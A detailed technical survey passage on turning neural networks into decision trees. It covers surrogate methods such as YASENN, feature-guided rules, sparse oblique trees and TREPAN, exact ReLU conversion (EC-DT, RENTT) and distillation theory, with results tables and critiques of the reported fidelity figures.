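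### Letting the output guide the partition

K-means groups activations by distance, without using the network's outputs. YASENN, which Zharov and colleagues proposed in 2018, also gives each input a sequence of labels, but it chooses its splits to predict the network's output. It fits a small tree to the raw input and another to each hidden layer's activations. Each tree predicts the part of the network's class scores that the earlier trees missed. The sequence of leaves an input reaches is its code, and a separate model describes each code in terms of the input variables.

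In a test on film reviews, the method produced 16 codes. Zharov and colleagues examined two that led to a positive prediction. Reviews with the first code used openly positive words, while those with the second only lacked negative ones. The trees and the network assigned the same class to 100% of training reviews with the first code and 94% with the second. These figures cover only two codes, and the researchers did not aim to optimise or measure overall fidelity.

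### Rules on single neurons

Cluster paths and YASENN create groups that people name afterwards, whereas feature-guided analysis starts with a named feature, such as a shadow on a runway. A person marks whether each image shows the feature. The method then fits a tree that predicts the mark from one layer's activations, testing a single neuron at each node. It keeps only pure leaves, where every training image has the same mark. The path to each pure leaf becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present".

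Precision again measures how often a rule is right. Recall is a kind of coverage, the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule. Both scores compare the rule with the marks, so they measure agreement with the network only if the marks are the network's own outputs.

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on new data because that study's code and one of its datasets were not public. For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training images.

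| Images | Study | Average precision | Average recall | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways | Original | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Driving scenes | Original | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits | Replication | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma tissue | Replication | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The higher precision in the replication is probably due largely to the choice of features. The original features included shadows, skid marks and parked vehicles, which were not classes the networks had been trained to predict. The replication used the classes themselves, such as "digit 3", or sets of classes, such as the digits with a straight line. A network trained to classify digits should have activations that separate them.

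Some of the digit rules rely mostly on neurons close to the network's output. The layers available for these rules included the last one before the final probabilities, which has one neuron per digit. The rule for 3 begins by requiring that neuron 3 of this layer exceed 7.00, which in effect means that the network's score for 3 is high. The rules for 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 begin in the same way with their own neurons.

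The lymphoma result has a different weakness, because the rules were never applied to uncertain cases. Doctors had labelled whole tissue images, but the networks classify small patches, so Formica and colleagues took the patch labels from an existing network and kept only the patches it classified with a score above 95%.

Recall also varied much more than precision. On the digits, average recall ranged from 60% to 82% across three networks, while precision stayed above 99.5%. Changing which images the network trained on moved average recall by up to 10 points for digits and 23 points for lymphoma. So a rule with 60% recall on one network may have a counterpart with much higher or lower recall on another network that does the same task.

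### Joining the rules together

If one rule misses many images, a natural remedy is to accept any of several rules. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, join rules from the same tree with "or". Leaves don't overlap, so the rules' recalls simply add up:

$$\text{recall}(R_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } R_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{recall}(R_i).$$

The combined precision is the average of the rules' precisions, weighted by how many images satisfy each rule. In the paper's example, one rule correctly accepts 2,900 images and wrongly accepts 31, while another correctly accepts 1,100 and wrongly accepts 221. The rules' recalls of 72.5% and 27.5% add up to 100%. Together they accept 4,252 images, 4,000 of them correctly, so the combined precision is 94.1%.

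Joining the ten largest rules for each feature raised average recall on the digits from 59.6% to 85.3% and lowered precision from 99.7% to 98.8%. On the lymphoma patches, recall rose from 53.9% to 84.7% and precision fell by 0.7 percentage points.

Higher recall requires longer explanations. To reach 95% recall on the training digits, the average explanation grew from about 20 conditions to 780, and recall on test images was still only about 92%. This growth is expected because adding leaves gradually restores the whole tree. For a lymphoma network with extra layers, however, a single rule of four or five conditions already had 89% recall, and eleven conditions were enough for 96%. The length of the single-neuron rules needed to describe a feature therefore depends a great deal on the network.

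### Changing the network to make its parts nameable

In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2019), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to give the hidden features meanings before building a tree. They used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small pattern detectors called filters. They modified and retrained each network so that every filter in its top convolutional layer would respond to one part of an animal, such as the head. People then labeled the filters with part names.

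For each image of the animal, the method calculates how strongly each filter affects the network's score. It starts with a separate leaf for every image and repeatedly merges nodes with similar patterns of filter effects. Each node of the resulting tree stands for a typical reason for the prediction, such as reliance on the head and feet. At each branch, a new image goes to the child whose pattern is most similar to its own, so the tree has no threshold tests.

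Zhang and colleagues compared each node's estimated contributions with those calculated for the individual image, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For one network and a dataset of 30 animal categories, the tree had about five nodes at its most general level. Classification based on these nodes was 94.4% accurate, close to the network's 96.7%, but the contributions matched at only 0.23. At a much finer level, with about 400 nodes, the match rose to 0.65 while accuracy fell to 88.7%. The level with few enough nodes for a person to read therefore predicted the class well but gave a poor account of what produced it. The tree also explains the retrained network, which may work differently from the original.

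### Replacing the last layers with slanted tests

Sparse oblique trees leave the network as it is and imitate only part of it. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, split a network into a feature extractor $\Phi$, usually the convolutional layers, and a classifier $M$, the layers that follow. A tree $T$ then takes over from $M$:

$$f(x) = M(\Phi(x)), \qquad g(x) = T(\Phi(x)).$$

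Each node of the tree tests whether a weighted sum of activations, $w_i \cdot z + b_i$ with $z = \Phi(x)$, is at least zero. "Sparse" means that most of the weights are zero. Hada and colleagues argue that trees with single-variable tests are poorly suited to this, because a network has many correlated activations.

Instead of a greedy algorithm, they use a method called Tree Alternating Optimization. It starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights, then reduces

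$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, T(z_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ is the penalty on the size of the weights. The method improves one node at a time while the others stay fixed. For each input that reaches a node, it checks which branch would currently give the better prediction. It then fits a sparse linear classifier that sends inputs to their better branches. Each leaf takes the most common class among its inputs. After many passes, the penalty may have reduced all the weights in a node to zero, in which case the node sends every input the same way and the algorithm removes it.

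Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) summarised their results in a workshop paper of the same title. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) applied the idea to Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*.

| Network and task | Activations available | Network's test error | Tree's test error | Tree |
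|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 16 kinds of object | 8,192 | 6.79% | 7.90% | 39 nodes, using 1,366 activations |
| VGG16, smaller tree | 8,192 | 6.79% | 9.56% | 31 nodes, using 408 activations |
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 800 | 0.61% | 1.67% | 27 nodes |
| LeNet-5, clothing | 400 | about 10.7% | 11.7% | 23 nodes, with 1,298 non-zero weights |

The trees are small for their accuracy. On the clothing data, the best tree that CART, the standard greedy algorithm, built from the same activations had 5,567 nodes and a test error of 23.4%. Most of the improvement came from slanted tests, since the new algorithm with single-variable tests still needed 4,400 nodes and had an error of 21.8%.

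Similar error rates are weaker evidence that a tree agrees with its network. By the inequality for two accuracies, the larger VGG16 tree could match its network on 85% to 99% of test images, and the clothing tree on 78% to 99%. Hada and colleagues also compare the VGG16 tree's predictions with the network's in a colour-coded grid, and describe them as the same for almost all test images. Reporting an agreement rate would make this result easier to compare with those of other surrogates.

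They also fitted their trees to the true labels, so the trees are not surrogates in the strict sense. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán fitted theirs to the network's outputs instead, and point out that the choice matters little when a network makes almost no errors on its training data. That holds for VGG16, whose training error was 0.2%. The clothing network had a training error of roughly 4%, so the two sets of labels would have differed more.

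Node counts also understate the complexity of these trees. The clothing tree has only eleven tests, but each one sums between 32 and 219 activations. To make the tests easier to interpret, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán map which parts of the image each test's neurons respond to. One test, which separates bags from sneakers, relies mainly on an area where a bag has its top-left corner and a shoe has empty space.

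### Using the tree to change the network's answer

Sparse oblique trees can predict what will happen if someone alters the activations, an advantage that agreement scores don't measure. ReLU activations are never negative, and the constants $b_i$ in the VGG16 tree were practically zero. If an analyst sets every positively weighted activation at a node to zero and keeps a few negatively weighted ones above zero, the node's sum is therefore negative and every input takes the same branch. By doing this at each node along a path, the analyst can force the tree to return a chosen class.

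Hada and colleagues applied such changes to the network itself, leaving its last layers in place. The network's answers usually changed as the tree predicted. About 200 of the 8,192 activations were critical for a typical change. Forcing all images into one class worked in most cases, but preventing the network from predicting a particular class failed for some images. When they kept only the 1,366 activations that the tree uses, the network still gave nearly all its original answers.

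These experiments show that the selected activations affect the network's output, which matching predictions alone can't establish. They don't show that the last layers combine the activations in the tree's order, and the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tried a more natural change by drawing in the missing top-left corner of a bag that both the network and the tree had mistaken for a shoe. Both then classified it correctly, though this was a single image.

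## Can a network be converted into a tree exactly?

A sparse oblique tree approximates the last layers of a network but is not guaranteed to match them on every input. For a ReLU network, the weights are enough to construct a tree with oblique splits that returns the network's output for every input, without fitting anything to data. However, the tree for a hundred neurons may have more leaves than any computer could store.

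### A network made of linear pieces

A ReLU neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive and returns zero otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of neurons that are active for it. Inputs that share a pattern form a region on which the network is linear, because for all of them it multiplies by the same weights, adds, and sets the same neurons to zero.

For a network with $L$ hidden layers, and with the constants folded into the weights, this gives

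$$f(x) = W_L A_L W_{L-1} A_{L-1} \cdots W_1 A_1 W_0\, x .$$

Each $W$ holds the weights between two layers. Each $A_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in layer $\ell$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Only the $A$ matrices change from region to region.

The root of the tree tests whether the first neuron in the first hidden layer has a positive weighted sum of the inputs, which is an oblique split. The next level tests the second neuron, and so on through the layer. At the end of the first layer, each branch corresponds to a fixed set of active neurons. Within a branch, a second-layer neuron's sum is therefore also a weighted sum of the raw inputs, and testing it is another oblique split, although the weights differ between branches. After the last neuron, each leaf holds the linear function for its pattern of active neurons.

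Every input follows the path for its own pattern, so the tree has perfect fidelity on any evaluation distribution. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) states this as a theorem for every feedforward ReLU network. The leaves differ from those of an ordinary decision tree, each of which holds one fixed answer. If the network is a classifier, each leaf still has to calculate the class scores and compare them, which amounts to more oblique tests.

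### Equal outputs and equal labels

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $\max(0, x-1)$ and $\max(0, 2-x)$. Its output is the first minus the second.

| Region | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 1$ | 0 | $2-x$ | $x-2$ |
| $1 < x < 2$ | $x-1$ | $2-x$ | $2x-3$ |
| $x \ge 2$ | $x-1$ | 0 | $x-1$ |

The exact tree first tests whether $x > 1$ and then whether $x < 2$. If $x$ is at most 1, it is also less than 2, so that branch doesn't need the second test and the tree has three leaves. The fourth pattern, with both neurons inactive, is impossible because $x$ would have to be at most 1 and at least 2.

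Now suppose the network is a classifier that labels an input "yes" when the output is positive. The output is negative throughout the first region, crosses zero at $x = 1.5$ in the second, and is positive throughout the third. A tree with the single split "x > 1.5" therefore gives the same label as the network for every input. The tree can't reproduce the outputs, which are −2 at $x = 0$, 0.2 at $x = 1.6$ and 4 at $x = 5$. It also doesn't include either of the points where the network changes slope, and a model that computed $x - 1.5$ would get the same tree.

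If a bank needs only the decisions, there may therefore be an exact tree much smaller than the one the conversion builds. The conversion won't produce it, because it works through the neurons one by one whether or not they affect the label.

### How many regions there are

With $n$ ReLU neurons there are $2^n$ conceivable activation patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Many of them cannot occur when the network has few inputs. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at a single point, so $n$ neurons create at most $n+1$ regions. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a line. The $k$th line crosses the earlier lines at most $k-1$ times and so adds at most $k$ regions, which gives at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ regions in total, or 56 for ten neurons. With at least as many inputs as neurons, however, all $2^n$ patterns can occur.

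In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee build networks in which $M$ neurons can represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share parameters. Converting a network into a tree undoes this sharing by writing out every branch separately.

Real data may fall in only some of a network's regions. In the loan network from the TreeView example, the four neurons switch at incomes of 30 and 25 and at debts of 5 and 4. Only nine of the 16 on/off patterns are possible, and the eight applications produce six of them, whereas TreeView's clustering put the same applications in four cells. A tree with one path for each of these six patterns matches the network on all eight applications, including application C, which the TreeView tree got wrong.

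But an applicant with an income of 22 and a debt of 9 activates only neurons 3 and 4. None of the eight applications had that pattern, so the pruned tree has no path for this applicant. Pruning to the observed patterns keeps fidelity at 100% wherever a path exists, but coverage may fall below 100%. The share of new inputs whose patterns are in the tree gives an estimate of coverage.

### The first conversion algorithms

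Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass turned the construction into an algorithm called EC-DT in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They tested it on 16 public datasets, using 100 networks per dataset, each with two hidden layers of five neurons. A complete tree for ten neurons has 1,024 leaves, but after pruning, the average ranged from about 10 to 81, depending on the dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues pruned their trees with the method used in C5, a standard tree algorithm. This method estimates from data whether a branch is worth keeping. On every dataset, the pruned trees had the same average accuracy as the networks, to two decimal places. This is good evidence that the pruned trees match the networks on the test data, but it doesn't prove that they match on other inputs, because the argument for exactness covers only the unpruned tree.

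They also tried two approximate methods. One fits an ordinary C5 tree to the network's answers. The other, Deep C-Net, fits a C5 tree to the activations of the last hidden layer and then rewrites its thresholds as weighted sums of the inputs. The results for a dataset called "balance", where the networks were right on 95.1% of cases, show what each method gives up:

| Tree | Accuracy | Leaves | Conditions per leaf |
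|---|---|---|---|
| C5 on the network's answers | 78.0% | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| Deep C-Net | 92.3% | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| EC-DT | 95.1% | 20.4 | 10.0 |

The exact tree has about as many leaves as the C5 tree, but its rules have more than three times as many conditions, and each condition combines several variables. In a dataset for recognising human skin from colour, one C5 rule requires blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. The EC-DT rule that Nguyen and colleagues print beside it has eleven conditions, each a weighted sum of all three colours. They suggest drawing the region on a colour map instead. This works well with three variables, but it would not work for a dataset with thirty.

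Copying the networks exactly was not always worthwhile, because C5 trees fitted directly to the true labels were more accurate than the networks on six of the 16 datasets. On the skin dataset, the networks averaged 94.4% accuracy, while a C5 tree reached 99.9%.

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) claimed more broadly that a tree can exactly represent a network with any activation function. For ReLU, this follows from the construction above. The claim is harder to accept in practice for smooth functions such as tanh, because a tree with finitely many linear leaves can't reproduce a curve exactly. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) treat the conversion of such networks as an approximation, and note that improving it with more linear segments makes the tree exponentially larger.

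### RENTT builds only the paths that data follow

Monke and colleagues introduced an algorithm called RENTT in November 2025. EC-DT builds the whole tree and then prunes it, whereas RENTT never creates the unused branches. It goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Run the data through the layer and record which activation patterns occur, continuing from the patterns already found in earlier layers.
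2. For each pattern that occurs, multiply the weight matrices to get the layer's sums as functions of the raw inputs.
3. Add nodes that hold the pattern, these combined weights and the records that reached them.

On three small datasets of 150 to 1,728 records, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and EC-DT's as the number of neurons to the power 19. Extrapolating to 10,000 neurons gives a running time of 3 to 30 minutes for RENTT and about $10^{57}$ seconds for EC-DT. RENTT would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and EC-DT more than $10^{23}$ gigabytes.

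The extrapolation, if anything, underestimates EC-DT's requirements. A complete tree for 10,000 neurons has about $10^{3010}$ leaves, and a power law fitted to small networks can't capture that kind of growth. RENTT avoids this growth by building only part of the tree. Each record follows only one path, so $N$ records and $n$ neurons produce at most about $N \times n$ nodes. Its estimates for 10,000 neurons would therefore presumably be much higher for a dataset with a million records.

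The trees in the experiments varied enormously in size:

| Task | Records | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | artificial | 12 | 4,096 | 39 |
| Linear function of three numbers | artificial | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
| Iris species | 150 | 12 | 4,096 | 114 |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 12 | 4,096 | 159 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 12 | 4,096 | 398 |
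| Forest cover type | 581,012 | 96 | about $8 \times 10^{28}$ | 7,638,684 |

The first two rows show the same thing as the split at 1.5. An absolute value function has two linear pieces and a linear function has one, but their trees have 39 and 48 nodes. The networks approximated both functions almost perfectly, so most of these nodes mark where a neuron switches on or off with little effect on the output.

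The forest tree has about 13 nodes for every record in the dataset. The network it came from has 54 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and seven classes. With one output neuron per class, that makes about 5,800 weights and constants. The tree meant to explain the network has more than a thousand times as many nodes. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are too complex to read directly.

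In all the experiments, the tree's error or accuracy equalled the network's. However, the trees were pruned using the training and test data together, so every test record was certain to have a path. The result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often a new input would lack a path. The program can add a missing path if it still has the original network. Pruning only the patterns that no input can produce would guarantee a path for every input, but it would take much more computation.

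A missing path could serve as a warning. The nodes store the records that reached them, so a developer can see which regions contain few training examples and trust the network's answers there less.

### What the leaves reveal about each variable

A tree with seven million nodes is too large to read, so Monke and colleagues summarise its leaves as importance scores. They distinguish a variable's effect, which is its coefficient in the leaf's linear function, from its contribution, which is the coefficient times the variable's value. In the network with one input, the output at $x = 1.6$ is $2x - 3$. The effect is 2, the contribution is 3.2, and adding the constant −3 gives the output, 0.2. At $x = 2.5$, which falls in a different leaf, the effect is 1.

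These numbers are exact for the network, but only within one region. The effect of 2 at $x = 1.6$ would mislead anyone asking about $x = 3$. If the network has millions of small regions, a typical effect may hold for only tiny changes to the input.

Monke and colleagues call their scores the "ground truth" and measure other methods against them. In one test, on a network trained on the function $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, RENTT recovered the effect of 4 for the first variable. Shapley effects, an older method, measure how much of the output's variance each variable accounts for, which depends on the square of its coefficient. If the variables have a similar spread, the first variable's score should be 16 times the second's. The scores were 0.057 and 0.0034, a ratio of about 17. Monke and colleagues count this as a distortion of the true ratio of four to one, but it is a reasonable result for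 a method that measures variance.

The same problem affects the larger comparisons. On classification tasks, RENTT's contributions differed from those of LIME and two similar local methods, SHAP and BreakDown, by about 1,700% to 10,400% of their average size. The methods use different baselines, and RENTT's contributions describe the network's output before the last step converts class scores into probabilities. Either difference could create large gaps even if all the methods described the network correctly. Monke and colleagues concede that "importance" has several meanings and that such a comparison may favour whichever meaning its authors prefer.

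Monke and colleagues also applied the three local methods to each network and its equivalent tree. Each method should give nearly identical results for the two, but on several classification tasks BreakDown's scores differed by more than 200%. They suggest that these methods may be sensitive to sharp class boundaries, or that very small average scores inflate the percentages. Pruning is another possible cause, because the three methods query artificial inputs and the pruned tree may have had no path for some of them.

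Speed is a clearer advantage. Once the tree was built, reading a set of local scores from it took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, at least 300 times faster than the other methods.

### Why images are harder

The theory behind RENTT extends to convolutional networks, because a filter that scans an image also computes weighted sums of pixels. The published code handles only fully connected networks, and images will probably be difficult because the tree needs a level of tests for each activation. A small first layer with 32 filters of three by three pixels, applied to an image of 28 by 28 pixels, computes 32 × 26 × 26 = 21,632 activations.

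Convolutional networks often follow such a layer with max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block. To find the largest, the tree built by RENTT's method compares every pair, so a block of four activations takes six comparisons, and the 5,408 blocks in this example take 32,448. Including the first convolutional layer's own tests, one image would pass through more than 54,000 tests before reaching the second convolutional layer. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, multiply the depth of the tree by the number of steps.

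### When the network has learned a small tree

The conversions above work on any ReLU network but usually produce an enormous tree. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studies what is possible when the network computes the same function as some small, unknown tree with single-variable tests.

The paper defines the task as PAC-distillation (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"). An algorithm receives the full network $f$ and random inputs from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must return a model $g$ from a simpler class, such as small trees, whose fidelity on $\mathcal{D}$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

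An ordinary learning algorithm would see only the labels of the random inputs, but this one can also inspect the network's weights and activations. This access matters because finding the small tree with queries alone is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Boix-Adserà's theorem needs one further assumption, the linear representation property. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all the network's activations on input $x$, where every input variable is either 0 or 1. Each path down the hidden tree, starting from the root and stopping at any node, corresponds to a set of conditions $S$, for example "high income and low debt". Let $\mathrm{AND}_S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise. The property requires that for every such path there are weights $w_S$, with length at most $\tau$, such that

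$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x .$$

A single neuron can represent "a and b". For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ has an activation of 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. More often, the weights would combine many neurons.

The algorithm has two phases. The first starts with the empty set of conditions and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate set $S$, it fits a linear function of the activations, called a linear probe, to $\mathrm{AND}_S$. It extends a candidate only if the probe fits well with small weights. The proof shows that a network can't represent very many AND functions in this way, so the list of candidates stays short.

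The second phase assembles a tree from the surviving candidates. For each set of conditions, it estimates

$$v_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{AND}_S(x)\,(2f(x)-1)\big],$$

which is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions and get the answer 1 from the network, minus the share that meet them and get 0. If the values are 30% and 10%, then $v_S$ is 0.2, and a leaf with these conditions should answer 1. Adding up $v_S$ over the leaves that answer 1 and subtracting it for those that answer 0 gives $2F - 1$, where $F$ is the tree's fidelity. Dynamic programming, which solves small subtrees first and reuses the results, finds the tree that maximises this sum. Unlike a greedy algorithm, it can't get stuck with a bad first split.

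If the inputs are uniformly random, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of neurons, the size of the tree and the other quantities in the theorem. For other distributions, the running time is also polynomial in $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth, so the result is most useful for shallow trees. A separate theorem in the paper shows that if arbitrarily close imitation is possible, about $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ inputs are enough, however complicated the models are, although finding the right imitation may take a very long time.

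To test the algorithm, Boix-Adserà generated random trees on 100 binary variables, five for each depth from two to five, and trained a five-layer network to imitate each one. The practical version keeps the $k$ candidates with the best probes at each step. It recovered all the trees of depth two with $k = 10$. For deeper trees, the results depended on $k$:

| Depth | $k$ | Average share of inputs correct | Probes | Share of all possible probes |
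|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 97% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 48,894 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 10 | 81% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 74% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 98% | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The search found nearly every tree after examining a tiny fraction of the possible conditions, so the activations must have indicated which conditions to examine. This supports the linear representation property for these networks, at least approximately. But each network was trained on data generated by a small tree. Boix-Adserà notes that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express, and leaves experiments on less artificial data for later. For a network trained on medical records or photographs, nobody knows in advance whether a small tree can express the function it learned.

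### Checking that a tree is exact

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) proved in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* that checking whether a small tree always gives the same label as an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. Finding the smallest tree that matches the ensemble everywhere is also NP-hard.

The difficulty can be seen in 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of $m$ clauses such as "a or b or not c". An ensemble can encode this problem with one small tree for each clause, which votes "yes" if the clause holds, and $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". The majority is then "yes" only if all $m$ clauses hold. A one-leaf tree that always answers "no" therefore matches the ensemble on every input if and only if the clauses can't all be satisfied, so checking the match means solving 3-SAT. A ReLU network can encode the same problem over yes-or-no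 inputs, with one neuron for each clause, so the difficulty applies to networks too.

The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same output everywhere inside a box. With 20 variables and five thresholds on each, there are $6^{20}$ boxes, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. Vidal and colleagues nevertheless found the smallest exact trees for many practical datasets, using dynamic programming and rules that let them skip most of the boxes. As Vidal and Ferry point out, an NP-hard problem isn't necessarily intractable in practice.

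The resulting trees can still be hard to read. In the worst case, their depth equals the sum of the depths of the trees in the ensemble, though it was generally lower in the experiments. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), the resulting trees also contain many regions that do little to help classify actual cases.

Each step in converting a ReLU network to a tree preserves the output, so the resulting tree doesn't need to be checked against the network. Confirming that a smaller tree found another way, such as the single split at 1.5, always gives the network's label takes one comparison in each of the network's three regions. For a network with a hundred neurons, the same procedure could take up to $2^{100}$ comparisons.

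## How are trees built by querying the network alone?

Query-only methods build trees from the network's outputs, without the weights that exact conversion requires. They divide the input space and get each new label with a single query.

Ordinary tree-building runs short of data as the tree grows. Five rounds of even splits divide 1,000 records into 32 groups of about 31. Among the ten borrowers, only borrower 8 had an income above 31 and a debt above 10, and one record is too few to choose a sensible next split. Because querying the network for labels takes little effort, an analyst can make up for the shortage by inventing a thousand more applicants who meet both conditions and recording the network's decisions on them.

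### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN on this idea in 1995. They treat the network as an oracle, a source that can label any input, and count its answers as correct by definition. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network's answers and start with a tree of one leaf.
2. Take the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there.
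3. Gather at least 1,000 inputs for that leaf. Use the training examples that reach it, and add artificial inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the root.
4. Choose the best split and make the leaf an internal node.
5. Query the network about each new leaf. If nearly all inputs there get the same class, leave it alone. Otherwise, add it to the list of leaves to split.
6. Stop when the list is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

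The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that reach a leaf and for which the leaf's answer differs from the network's. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. One with 10% of the inputs and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN would split it first. Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start the next, but TREPAN's best-first order lets the analyst stop at any tree size with the leaves that had the largest known disagreements already split.

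TREPAN also splits on m-of-n tests, which hold if at least $m$ of their $n$ conditions hold, for example "at least two of income ≤ 31, debt > 10 and a missed payment". An ordinary tree would need five single-variable tests to express the same rule. To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, each time either keeping $m$ or raising it by one.

TREPAN creates an artificial input by drawing each variable's value separately from that variable's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path. If several m-of-n tests on one path shared variables, finding an input that satisfied them all could be as hard as the logic problems behind the NP-hardness results for exact trees. TREPAN therefore uses each variable in at most one m-of-n test per path.

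The stopping test in step 5 asks whether the most common class accounts for at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the leaf, with an error probability of at most $\delta$. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05. When every answer so far has been the same class, the number of inputs needed is

$$n = \frac{z^2(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon},$$

as Craven (1996) derives in the thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. Here $z$ is 1.645 for an error probability of 5%, which gives 52 inputs. The formula is an approximation, and the exact calculation, $0.95^n \le 0.05$, requires 59. Either way, the test tolerates small exceptions. If a bank's network refuses 3% of the applicants in a leaf, TREPAN may well close the leaf as a pure approval.

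### What the TREPAN trees reproduced

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, to recognise two kinds of DNA region (promoters, where the copying of a gene begins, and regions that code for proteins), and to predict US Congress members' party from their votes. They measured fidelity on real test examples rather than artificial ones.

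| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | C4.5's internal nodes | TREPAN's internal nodes (conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 (20.8) |

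The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters could be due to chance. The TREPAN trees had fewer nodes, but each node could hold several conditions. The TREPAN tree was clearly smaller in both nodes and conditions only for protein coding.

On promoters, the tree matched the true labels (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%). Each task has two classes, so the three percentages also determine what share of the network's errors the tree repeated: about 90% for heart disease, 83% for voting, 58% for protein coding and 40% for promoters. The promoter tree is therefore a decent classifier but a poor guide to the network's mistakes. Craven suggests in the thesis that this is because the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 variables, which a small tree can't do.

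The thesis also applied TREPAN to larger and more unusual models, including a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five internal nodes agreed with the network on the direction of the next day's change only about 80% of the time. Yet trading on the tree's predictions over the 216 test days would have earned nearly the same profit as trading on the network's. Craven attributes this to the many network outputs that were close to zero, where a tiny difference can reverse the predicted direction. The tree missed many of these small fluctuations but followed the large movements.

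Better sampling can require many queries. For the classification tasks in the thesis, Craven raised the minimum to 10,000 inputs per node and the limit to 31 internal nodes, so a full tree, which also has 32 leaves, could use about 630,000 labelled inputs. Labelling that many is easy with a small network run locally, but it could be expensive with a commercial model that charges for each query.

### When artificial inputs mislead

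Craven removed parts of TREPAN to see which mattered. One variant drew artificial inputs uniformly from the whole range of each variable, and another used none.

| Task | Examples | Fidelity with uniform sampling | Fidelity with no artificial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 20,000 | no marked drop | about the same |
| Stress in English words | 5,438 | lower | lower |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | much lower | higher |
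| Promoters | 468 | no marked drop | lower |
| Voting | 435 | no marked drop | about the same |
| Heart disease | 303 | lower | lower |

Artificial inputs helped on three of the six tasks. They made little difference for protein coding, probably because 20,000 real examples were already enough. For telephone faults, removing them raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%.

Craven attributes this to known dependencies among the telephone variables, which TREPAN ignores when it draws each value separately. Suppose, for example, that two yes-or-no variables are each true for half of all customers and always have the same value. Independent draws give them different values half the time. With three such pairs, seven in eight artificial customers would have a combination of values that never occurs. The algorithm would then use most of its splits to model the network's answers to impossible cases.

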